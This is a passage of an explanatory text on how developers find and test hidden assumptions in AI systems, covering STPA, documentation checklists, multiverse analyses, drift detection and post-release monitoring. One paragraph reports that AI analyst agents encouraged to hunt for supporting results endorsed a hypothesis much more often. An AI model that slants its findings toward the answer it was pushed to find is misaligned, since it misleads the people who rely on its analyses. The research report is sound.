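System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a systematic method for analysing what could go wrong. It treats safety as a control problem, so it also covers accidents in which every component works as specified. The invented fleet of 800 driverless cars can again serve as an example. A car at an unlit traffic signal asks a remote agent for permission to proceed, and a shift manager can suspend the service. The analysis has four steps.

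1. **Losses and hazards.** The analysts list what people want to avoid, such as injuries and delays to ambulances. They then identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that driverless cars block a traffic lane. Inverting it gives a safety constraint, that the cars must not block lanes.
2. **Control structure.** They draw who gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The agent gives the car permission to proceed, and the car sends camera images. The manager decides how many agents work and whether to suspend the service, using a display of waiting times.
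3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each instruction, they ask whether it could cause a hazard by being absent, by being present, by coming at the wrong time, or by lasting too long or not long enough.
4. **Loss scenarios.** They work out how each unsafe action could happen. Often the controller has a wrong picture of the thing it controls. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer switched off its thrusters in mid-air because vibration in the landing legs had registered as a touchdown.

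The permission to proceed alone brings out four assumptions.

| How the permission could be unsafe | Example | Assumption in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | A car waits in the lane and no agent answers. | An agent is free whenever a car asks. |
| Present | An agent sends the car into the path of a cyclist. | The cameras show everything the agent needs to see. |
| Late | The answer arrives after the traffic has changed. | The images are still current when the car acts. |
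| Too long-lasting | The car uses an old permission after a further stop. | Each permission expires when the car stops again. |

The manager's instruction to suspend the service depends on two more assumptions, that the manager will see a surge in time and that cars can reach the kerb without help. If the display shows the average wait over the past hour, the manager may notice a surge too late. If suspended cars stop where they are, they block lanes. In step 4, the analysts ask why no agent would be free. One possible cause is a power cut that makes hundreds of cars request help at once. The same power cut could also disable the mobile network that carries those requests.

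This list is easy to write after the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, so it doesn't prove that analysts would have thought of everything on it beforehand. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they helped develop the method, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the details, so independent trials would be more convincing.

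STPA also takes skill. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal version of its last step, partly because newcomers can get stuck there and reviewers need a way to find gaps. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, 2025), developers of machine-learning products rarely use such methods, which require experienced safety engineers and a lot of time.

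### Model cards, datasheets and checklists

Documentation is a cheaper way to prompt developers to think about assumptions. The four best-known tools cover different things.

| Tool | Subject | A question that can bring out an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Is this sample representative of a larger group, and how did you check? |
| Model card | A trained model | Which uses are out of scope? |
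| Model info sheet | A scientific claim that relies on a model's performance | Why is each input legitimate for this task? |
| REFORMS | A whole scientific study | Why do the data represent the population in your claim? |

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents a checklist of 32 items that 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. The items most useful for finding hidden assumptions require researchers to name the population their claim is about, say where the data came from, and justify treating the data as representative of that population. A researcher who had trained a model on approved loans and wanted to predict defaults among all applicants would have trouble giving that justification. Other items require researchers to explain how they dealt with related examples in the training and test data, which are a form of leakage, and to list contexts in which they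 do not expect the findings to hold. A stock phrase would satisfy a general request for "limitations" much more easily than it would satisfy these specific requests.

Mothilal and colleagues show that a completed documentation form can leave out the assumptions behind its answers. One question in the documentation for PaLM 2, a Google language model, was whether the developers had prioritised the perspectives of any groups of annotators, the people who label data. The answer was "No." If the aim was to hire annotators inclusively, that answer implies three unstated assumptions: that groups are equally represented by default, that doing nothing was better than favouring under-represented groups, and that hiring without priorities produces an inclusive workforce. One data scientist in the study goes straight to a language model's technical documents and treats its system card, a report that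 includes safety analysis, as "terms and conditions".

Some evidence suggests that checklists change behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues report that in 2018 about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included code and data. The next year the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose to over 75%. There was no comparison group, and sharing code was already becoming more common, so the checklist may not explain the whole increase. The figures also measure sharing, which makes errors easier to find but does not prevent them.

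Promises on forms are weaker evidence. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study in which researchers could not obtain the data for 93% of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had said they would share it on request. A checklist is therefore more useful when a reviewer or editor checks the answers. Leveson and Thomas go further and recommend that assessors look for evidence that a design is unsafe, because people asked to show that it is safe tend to emphasise evidence that it is.

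### Varying the choices in an analysis

Data analysts also make assumptions when they decide which cases to exclude, how to define a variable or which statistical model to fit. In a many-analyst study, separate teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. In the best-known example, described in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), 29 teams investigated whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. In a later study, described in *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 73 teams tested a hypothesis about immigration and social policy and disagreed even on the direction of the effect.

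Such studies can take years to organise. A multiverse analysis is a quicker alternative in which one team lists the defensible options for each choice and runs every combination. Five choices with three options each give 3⁵ = 243 analyses. The team can then see which choices affect the result.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a sepsis alert has led to faster treatment. Its analysts are unsure whether to include patients who were already taking antibiotics when the alert appeared, and whether to include patients transferred from elsewhere. The four combinations give these invented results.

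| | Transfers included | Transfers excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Patients already on antibiotics included | 4 minutes faster | 2 minutes faster |
| Patients already on antibiotics excluded | 30 minutes faster | 28 minutes faster |

Including or excluding transfers changes the answer by 2 minutes, and the decision about patients already on antibiotics changes it by 26. The hospital can keep the first assumption as it is and ask its doctors about the second. Averaging the four results to get 16 minutes would be a mistake, because it gives the options equal weight when they may not be equally reasonable.

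AI agents have made both kinds of study much cheaper. Bertran and colleagues ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with four language models, and an automated auditor accepted 3,303 as valid. The accepted analyses still disagreed, sometimes about the direction of the effect. Agents encouraged to hunt for supporting results endorsed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told it was implausible. Someone who wanted a particular answer could therefore generate many credible-looking analyses and publish one that gave it. The auditor was one of the four models doing the analyses, so it may have accepted mistakes it would have made itself.

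In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 copies of one coding agent tested six hypotheses about financial markets and varied about as much as human teams had. Comparing their analyses reveals the choices on which the agents differ, but not the assumptions they all share. For example, all 243 analyses of a sepsis alert could agree and still be wrong if they all define sepsis by billing codes.

A multiverse analysis also covers only the choices on its list. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that when Bertran and colleagues classified their agents' decisions, about a third of 1,120 items did not fit the list prepared in advance. In at least one case, a decision missing from the list changed the conclusion.

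### Other people's failures

Developers can also look for assumptions that have already failed in other systems. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, is one source. For each entry, a developer can work out what the people involved had assumed and ask whether the new system relies on the same assumption.

The entry on Zillow's home-buying business shows why the developer has to do some of this work. Its title attributes the closure, "allegedly", to an inaccurate pricing tool. The news report listed under the title, CNN's *Zillow to exit its home buying business, cut 25% of staff* (2021), also mentions shortages of labour and supplies and a backlog of unrenovated homes. Most of the evidence about managers' decisions came from the earnings call and later court papers. The entry is a good reason to ask what happens if forecasting errors exceed their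 historical range, but it does not establish why Zillow lost money.

Public databases also distort which failures seem common. A car that blocks a street has dozens of witnesses with cameras, whereas a patient whom an algorithm ranks too low for extra care may never know that the algorithm exists. If robotaxis and hospital software each fail 100 times, and journalists report half of the robotaxi failures but only one of the hospital failures, the database will have 50 entries about robotaxis and one about hospitals. Nobody can calculate failure rates from such counts without knowing how many systems are in use and how many failures go unreported.

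The databases are therefore best used to find questions to ask. The absence of a type of failure from them is not evidence of safety. Official filings can be more helpful when they describe the circumstances exactly, as Cruise's recall report did for the bus whose front section was hidden.

### Language models that list assumptions

Several recent tools use language models to find unstated assumptions. In *AssumptionMiner*, Wu (2026) studied programs that language models wrote from short instructions. One instruction was to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The resulting seven-line program assumed that the user wanted the numbers' positions instead of the numbers themselves, that only one pair would match, and that an empty list was the right answer if no pair did. A program like this can pass its tests even if it doesn't do what the user wanted.

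Wu's benchmark has 180 such tasks with 676 assumptions, or nearly four per task. The best combination of open models scored 0.82 on F1, which combines the share of suggestions that were right with the share of listed assumptions that were found. When a suggestion also had to identify the same design decision as the reference list, the best score fell to 0.66. Wu concludes that the problem is far from solved. People had verified the reference lists for only 30 of the tasks, and only 3% of the tasks involved security, where a wrong assumption can be especially harmful.

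In *HiddenLens*, Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026) describe a tool that looks for hidden assumptions in written software requirements. It picks out words that seem ambiguous, such as "quickly", and asks a language model what each one takes for granted. They report an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a method that looks for keywords, but the score is weak evidence, partly because a language model also produced annotations for the dataset. The tool can also miss assumptions, because they define a hidden assumption as something missing from the text, which no particular word need reveal. For example, "The car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop" contains no vague word, but a fleet that follows this rule may depend on the capacity of a help desk.

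The tool can also replace a hidden assumption with an arbitrary one. In a hospital example, "quickly" became "within 200 ms under normal load", a figure chosen from a language model's suggestions. The new requirement is testable, but doctors may not need that speed.

Other researchers have automated parts of hazard analysis. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues compared language models' work with real STPA models by engineers and researchers, and reported high accuracy. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind and identifies hazards in it, such as sending out a report before validation errors are resolved. For safety arguments more broadly, *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes language-model methods for finding weaknesses as promising,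 but notes that they have limited coverage and still need human judgement.

All the scores in these trials depend on a reference list that people or models wrote beforehand. If a tool finds a real assumption that is missing from the list, it counts as a mistake. The trials therefore measure how well a tool reproduces what others have noticed. A better trial would give the tool's suggestions to engineers and count how many led them to change a design. The tools are already useful for producing a first list with little effort. But a model that checks a design written by a similar model may miss the same assumptions, so an empty list is not good evidence that the design has no hidden assumptions.

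### An assumption register

Once somebody has found an assumption, the team needs to record it in a register, with one entry per assumption, so that the entry still makes sense when the assumption fails. The entry below is for the invented help desk, which receives about 400 requests an hour and can answer 500.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | No car blocks a lane for more than five minutes while waiting for an agent. |
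| Assumption | Cars ask for help independently of one another. |
| Evidence | In a year of records, the hourly number of requests varied about as much as independent requests would. |
| Gap in the evidence | The year included no large power cut, flood or network failure. |
| Sign of failure | More than 100 requests arrive within ten minutes. |
| Who acts | The shift manager stops new trips at once and tells cars near dark signals to pull over. |
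| When to review | The fleet exceeds 900 cars, or a software update changes when cars ask for help. |

The threshold follows from the assumption that requests are independent. If they are, about 67 arrive every ten minutes, and more than 100 will arrive by chance only about once in several months. In a fivefold surge, the hundredth request would arrive after about three minutes, while the queue was still short. The review point leaves some margin, since 1,000 cars would use the desk's entire capacity on an ordinary day.

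Naming one person matters because, as Leveson and Thomas put it, "If everyone is responsible for safety, then nobody is." The manager also needs the authority to stop trips without first asking someone whose job is to increase revenue.

The claim field shows the team which claim to reconsider when an engineer raises a doubt, for example by asking what a power cut would do. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends requiring the team to treat that claim as unsupported until the doubt is resolved. The same applies to every broader claim that depends on it, such as the claim that the fleet is safe to operate in the city. If the team dismisses the doubt, it should write down why. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reasoning, the underlying assumption and the possible severity, so that later reviewers can reopen the question when circumstances change.

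The entry also relies on the cars still being able to receive the manager's instruction to pull over, but a power cut that turns off the signals may also take down the mobile network. That assumption needs a separate entry, with a response that does not depend on the network.

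## Testing assumptions with data before and after release

The evidence in the help desk's register entry had a gap because the year of records included no large power cut. Developers can fill some such gaps before release with stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types, which differ in how the tester builds the test set.

### Three kinds of stress test

A stratified test divides a test set by some feature and scores each part separately. It can refute the assumption that the average score holds for every group. In 2020 Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. Doctors insert the drain to treat the collapse, so the model did best on patients they had already diagnosed.

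A shifted test uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as coming from a new camera or population. It can refute the assumption that a model will stay accurate on such data. D'Amour and colleagues tested scores that predict eye pressure from many genetic variants. People tend to inherit certain variants together, so developers usually pick one variant to represent each cluster. The researchers used data from mostly British volunteers to build 1,000 scores, each with different picks. The scores were about equally accurate for other British people, but their accuracy varied much more for non-British volunteers. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.14, so a developer could not have relied on the British results to choose a score for non-British people.

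A contrastive test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output responds as it should. It can refute an assumption about what the model relies on. *RoentMod* presents a program that adds the signs of one disease to a normal chest X-ray. When its developers gave the original and altered images to existing X-ray models, adding one disease also raised the predicted probability of others. Some of that increase may be reasonable, since different diseases can look alike. The test also assumes that the program changes only what its developers intended, which may not be true.

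Each of the three tests checks only an expectation that someone thought to state. For example, a model that does equally well on patients with and without chest drains may still fail on images from a new scanner.

### Negative controls

In a negative control, a developer asks a model to predict something that its inputs should not reveal. If the model succeeds, the inputs contain information that the developer did not know about. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained neural networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoid refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, where guessing would give 0.5. The researchers linked these results to other information in the images, such as differences between clinics and their equipment. A team that trains a similar network to predict knee pain therefore has to rule out the same explanation. Maps of the image regions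 that influenced the network would not rule it out, because the bean predictor had such maps too, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls them spurious.

Negative controls can also reveal leakage. In a textbook example, Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman generated 50 examples with 5,000 random inputs that had nothing to do with the label. They picked the 100 inputs that correlated best with the label across all 50 examples, and only then ran cross-validation. The estimated error rate averaged 3%, but the true rate was 50%.

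Developers can run the same check on real data by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of inputs. A score well above chance suggests leakage, but a score near chance does not rule it out. For example, if the developer shuffles labels one by one, two X-rays of the same patient no longer share a label, so the model gains nothing from recognising the patient and the check misses this form of leakage.

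### Drift tests and false alarms

After release, developers can compare recent inputs with a reference sample, usually from the training data. A two-sample test calculates a p-value, the probability that two samples from the same distribution would differ at least as much as these do. Developers raise an alarm if the p-value falls below a chosen level, such as 1%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, compares the share of each sample that falls below each possible value and uses the largest gap. If 40% of the reference patients but 55% of recent ones are under 50, the gap at that age is 15 percentage points.

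A team that tests 200 features a day at the 1% level will average two false alarms a day when nothing has changed. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.005% per feature, which keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to 1% or less. Over a year, that still allows three or four days with a false alarm. The stricter level also makes the tests less sensitive, so the team needs nearly twice as many examples to keep a 90% chance of detecting the same shift in a feature's average.

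Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not change. One detector was the population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring. It sorts a feature's values into ten bins and adds up (q − p) · ln(q/p), where p is a bin's share of the reference data and q its share of the recent data. Commonly, an index above 0.2 triggers an alarm. This happened on all 30 days with 50 examples a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on none with 300. The threshold is the same for every sample size, but chance alone produces an average index of roughly 9/n for n recent examples. When n = 50, that average is 0.18, just under the threshold, and any of the 14 features could cross it.

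Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction reduces false alarms but makes the tests less sensitive. This is true in theory, but the experiment is poor evidence for it because Singh's detailed counts are the same with and without the correction. The uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised alarms on fewer than one day in 30, although 14 independent tests at the 5% level should raise at least one on about half the days. The software may already have applied a correction.

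### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

With enough data, a drift test will detect differences too small to matter. Suppose patients' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years and the average rises by half a year. With 50,000 patients in each sample, that rise is more than five standard errors, but it would hardly affect most models.

Some shifts in the data improve a model's results. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tested a model on 3,000 cases from a survey of medical spending and changed the mix of people after the 500th case. For each person, the model predicted a range that was supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges contained it more often after the change than before, yet a standard test still raised an alarm.

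Concept drift can leave the mix of inputs unchanged, as with the new green mangoes, and the team then needs new labels to detect it. The team needs about 320 randomly chosen labelled cases to have a 90% chance of noticing a rise in a model's error rate from 5% to 10%, with a 1% chance of a false alarm.

Those labels often arrive late, so *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes accuracy tracking as better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) warn in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that predictions also alter the labels whenever clinicians act to prevent a predicted outcome, as in the heart-attack example.

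### Testing by betting

A team that repeats an ordinary statistical test every day will eventually get a false alarm. Sequential tests limit the probability of a false alarm however often the team looks. In one kind, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the hypothesis is true, every bet is fair and the expected capital stays at 1.

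The chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop on reaching 100 and expect to finish with more than 1, which is impossible in a fair game. This limits how often a stable process sets off an alarm, but most alarms could still be false if real changes are very rare.

The gambler's capital in such a game is called a conformal test martingale. "Conformal" refers to the way the test ranks each new example against earlier ones, and a martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use these steps:

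1. Train a model and set aside some other examples for calibration.
2. Give each calibration example, and then each new one, a score, such as the true value minus the prediction.
3. Calculate p, the share of scores so far that are lower than the latest one, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever came before.
4. Multiply the capital by 1 + ε(p − ½). The gambler chooses ε before seeing p, with 1 for a bet on high values, −1 for a bet on low values and 0 for no bet.
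5. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches 100.

If every p is 0.9, a gambler who bets on high values multiplies the capital by 1.4 each time and passes 100 after 14 examples. If p alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, each pair of examples multiplies the capital by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the gambler eventually loses nearly everything. Since nobody knows in advance which bet will win, Vovk and colleagues start with a third of the capital on each value of ε and reallocate 1% of the capital at every step.

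They applied the test to models that predict tasters' ratings of wine from chemical measurements. They trained the models on white wines, then switched to red. The capital shrank while the wines were still white, and rose to about 10⁷⁰ after the switch. In a repeated version of the experiment, the median alarm came after 70 red wines for a random forest and 55 for a neural network. It came after 29 with a score that ignored the ratings and measured only how unusual each wine's chemistry was, but that score would also raise an alarm even if the predictions were still accurate. The switch was artificial and abrupt, which makes it easier to detect than most real changes. *ICM Ensemble with Novel Betting Functions for Concept Drift* (2024) lists other uses of the method, including detecting anomalous flight behaviour.

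The test reacts slowly after a long quiet period because its capital may have shrunk. If the capital is down to a thousandth of the original stake, it has to grow 100,000-fold to reach 100 times the stake. One remedy, called CUSUM, compares the current capital with its lowest earlier value. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually occur and the threshold sets only the minimum average wait for the first one. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that existing detectors of this type can still have long delays. *What Changed?* (2026) reports that a betting test on simple artificial data raised no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes.

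The test cannot detect dependence that leaves the data exchangeable, as with mangoes from a single crate.

Prinster and colleagues adapted the method so that harmless shifts in the inputs do not raise an alarm. They run two martingales side by side, the first of which monitors only the inputs. When the first detects a change, the second starts reweighting the calibration data to match the new inputs and raises an alarm only if the model's errors still look unusual.

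| Inputs have changed | Errors unusual after reweighting | Suggested diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Mild covariate shift, no action needed |
| Yes | Yes | Covariate shift too large for reweighting to correct |
| No | Yes | Concept drift |

On the medical spending data, the method detected concept drift after 116 cases on average, compared with 537 for a method that tracks how often the prediction ranges miss the true value. The diagnosis is less certain than the detection, because if the inputs and the concept change together, someone using the table would attribute the problem to the inputs. Prinster and colleagues have since corrected an error in their theory by adding an assumption, and report that the experiments are unaffected.

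### Finding shortcut-dependent cases without group labels

The tests described so far require someone to name a feature or a change to check. Other methods involve looking for signs of a shortcut in the model itself. One method, from *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, is to train a very simple model on the same data. If it does about as well as a large network, both may be using a shortcut, though the task may also be easy.

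Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for the individual examples that break a shortcut. The test case is Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures, so a network can learn to classify the background. Kumar's idea is that such a network has to memorise the exceptions one by one, which makes its answers on them fragile. The method has four steps:

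1. Train the network until it fits the training data.
2. Blur every training picture and flag those for which the network changes its answer.
3. Divide each type of bird into flagged and unflagged pictures, which gives four groups.
4. Retrain from the original starting point, drawing equally from all four groups.

The method flagged about 70% of the pictures with a mismatched background and between 3.5% and 7.3% of the others. Because mismatched pictures are rare, they made up only 169 of the 462 it flagged. Retraining raised accuracy on the worst group, water birds on land, from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar used the true group labels. Overall accuracy rose from 85.8% to 88.9%.

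Kumar presents this as a first observation, from one dataset and one random seed, with no comparison against other methods. The method also assumes that the shortcut survives blurring. Blurring removes fine detail and keeps broad areas of colour, so it hides the bird more than the background. If the shortcut were a small watermark, blurring would probably remove it, and the method could flag the ordinary pictures instead of the exceptions.

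### What data from one domain cannot settle

Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Test* that no test can make up for certain gaps in the data when engineers have complete records of a system in one setting but only the inputs from a new one.

Suppose a power company accepts instability in at most 10% of operating conditions. Its records all come from mild weather, but 20% of next year's conditions will be hotter than any on record. Of two possible grids, grid A is always stable, while grid B behaves exactly like A in mild weather but becomes unstable in every hot condition, so it exceeds the limit. Both grids have the same mild-weather records and the same weather forecasts, which contain no information about stability. Any test based on these data must therefore raise an alarm equally often for both. If it raises a false alarm for grid A 5% of the time, it detects the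 danger in grid B only 5% of the time.

This resembles Poudel's argument about crises missing from the training data, but adds that even unlimited unlabelled data from the new setting do not help.

The proof applies only if conditions outside the old records make up more than the tolerated share, so it would not apply if 5% of next year's conditions were hotter than any in the old records. It also assumes that nobody has observed outcomes in the new setting, so a trial there can provide the missing evidence. Otherwise, the engineers need an assumption that links the two settings, such as a physical law that holds in hot weather.

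Zheng and colleagues use a version of label shift. Their program learns a summary of each set of conditions. They assume that the summaries of stable cases have the same distribution in both settings, that the same holds for unstable cases, and that only the proportions of stable and unstable cases can change. The engineers can then estimate the share of unstable cases much as the general practice estimated the prevalence of a disease. On two simulated mechanical systems and a power-grid benchmark, the method raised false alarms 10% to 14% of the time, close to its 10% target, and missed at most 2% of the dangerous shifts. An ordinary test on the inputs raised an alarm for every harmless shift in the two mechanical systems.

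For the power grid, however, the researchers created shifts by changing only the proportion of unstable cases, which guaranteed that their assumption held. The experiment shows that the method works when the assumption holds, but not that the assumption would hold in a heatwave.

### When an assumption fails in use

A team that detects a failed assumption can have the system abstain, meaning it passes uncertain or unfamiliar cases to a person. But if a new scanner makes most scans look unfamiliar, the system could send doctors more scans than they can check, much as a surge of requests overwhelmed the robotaxi help desk.

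The team can also fall back on another method, which should not rely on the assumption that has just failed. An older model trained on the same hospital's scans may have the same trouble with the new scanner, while a radiologist probably won't. Weather forecasters have a better fallback on days of record heat, a conventional model based on physics.

A third response is to limit the conditions in which the model is used, for example to scanners the team has tested. This works only if someone can tell when a case falls outside those limits. It is easy to check which scanner model is in use, but Waymo had much more trouble predicting which streets would flood.

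Retraining a model in response to an alarm can make it worse. Vaquet and Hinder (2026) tested this in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* by generating 500 data streams for each of four artificial tasks, with one abrupt change in every stream. Their models learned continuously and restarted from scratch whenever a detector raised an alarm. In 26 of 36 combinations of task, model and detector, more false alarms were associated with higher error. On the task with the mildest change, models that never restarted did about as well as those with a perfect detector. The streams had only 1,000 examples each, so a restart discarded a large part of what a model had learned, and it would probably do less harm in a longer stream. Vaquet and Hinder also cite an earlier evaluation in which drift in real datasets raised models' losses only slightly.

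*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends choosing among review, recalibration, retraining, restriction and withdrawal according to the risk. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* adds that monitoring needs an owner and "stop rules". Setting those rules before release helps because a team under pressure to keep a system running can find reasons to dismiss an alarm.

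### How well monitoring works in practice

Many organisations do not monitor their systems. Among US hospitals that used machine learning in 2024, 58.1% evaluated or monitored it after introducing it, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. The share that checked accuracy for all or most of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after release. These figures count plans and activities, so a hospital that looks at average accuracy once a year could count as monitoring, even though it might miss a failure that lasted for months.

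Organisations have little settled guidance on how to monitor deployed AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) reports that participants lacked trusted standards and were often unsure what to measure. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once somebody had detected an anomaly. Even an alarm with a good statistical guarantee is of little use without a plan for responding to it.

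Few results from monitors in operation have been published. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* finds many proposed techniques for monitoring clinical AI but few reports of their use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a review of hospital AI, includes one of the few measured cases. A model for diagnosing COVID-19 kept an AUC of about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks of use, varying between 0.66 and 0.74 across the four quarters of that period. Judging whether that variation was drift or chance requires knowing how many patients each quarter included.

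*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a robot monitor, tested mostly in simulation, that keeps learning after release and tries to predict when the robot will fail at a task. On one set of tasks, it raised an alarm in 48% of failing attempts within the time taken by the quickest successful attempt, compared with 39% for a monitor that stayed fixed. Even those alarms may come too late to prevent the failure. The monitor raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful attempts under most conditions, but in 19% to 37% when several changes happened together. The tests on real robots had only five calibration runs, too few to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate.
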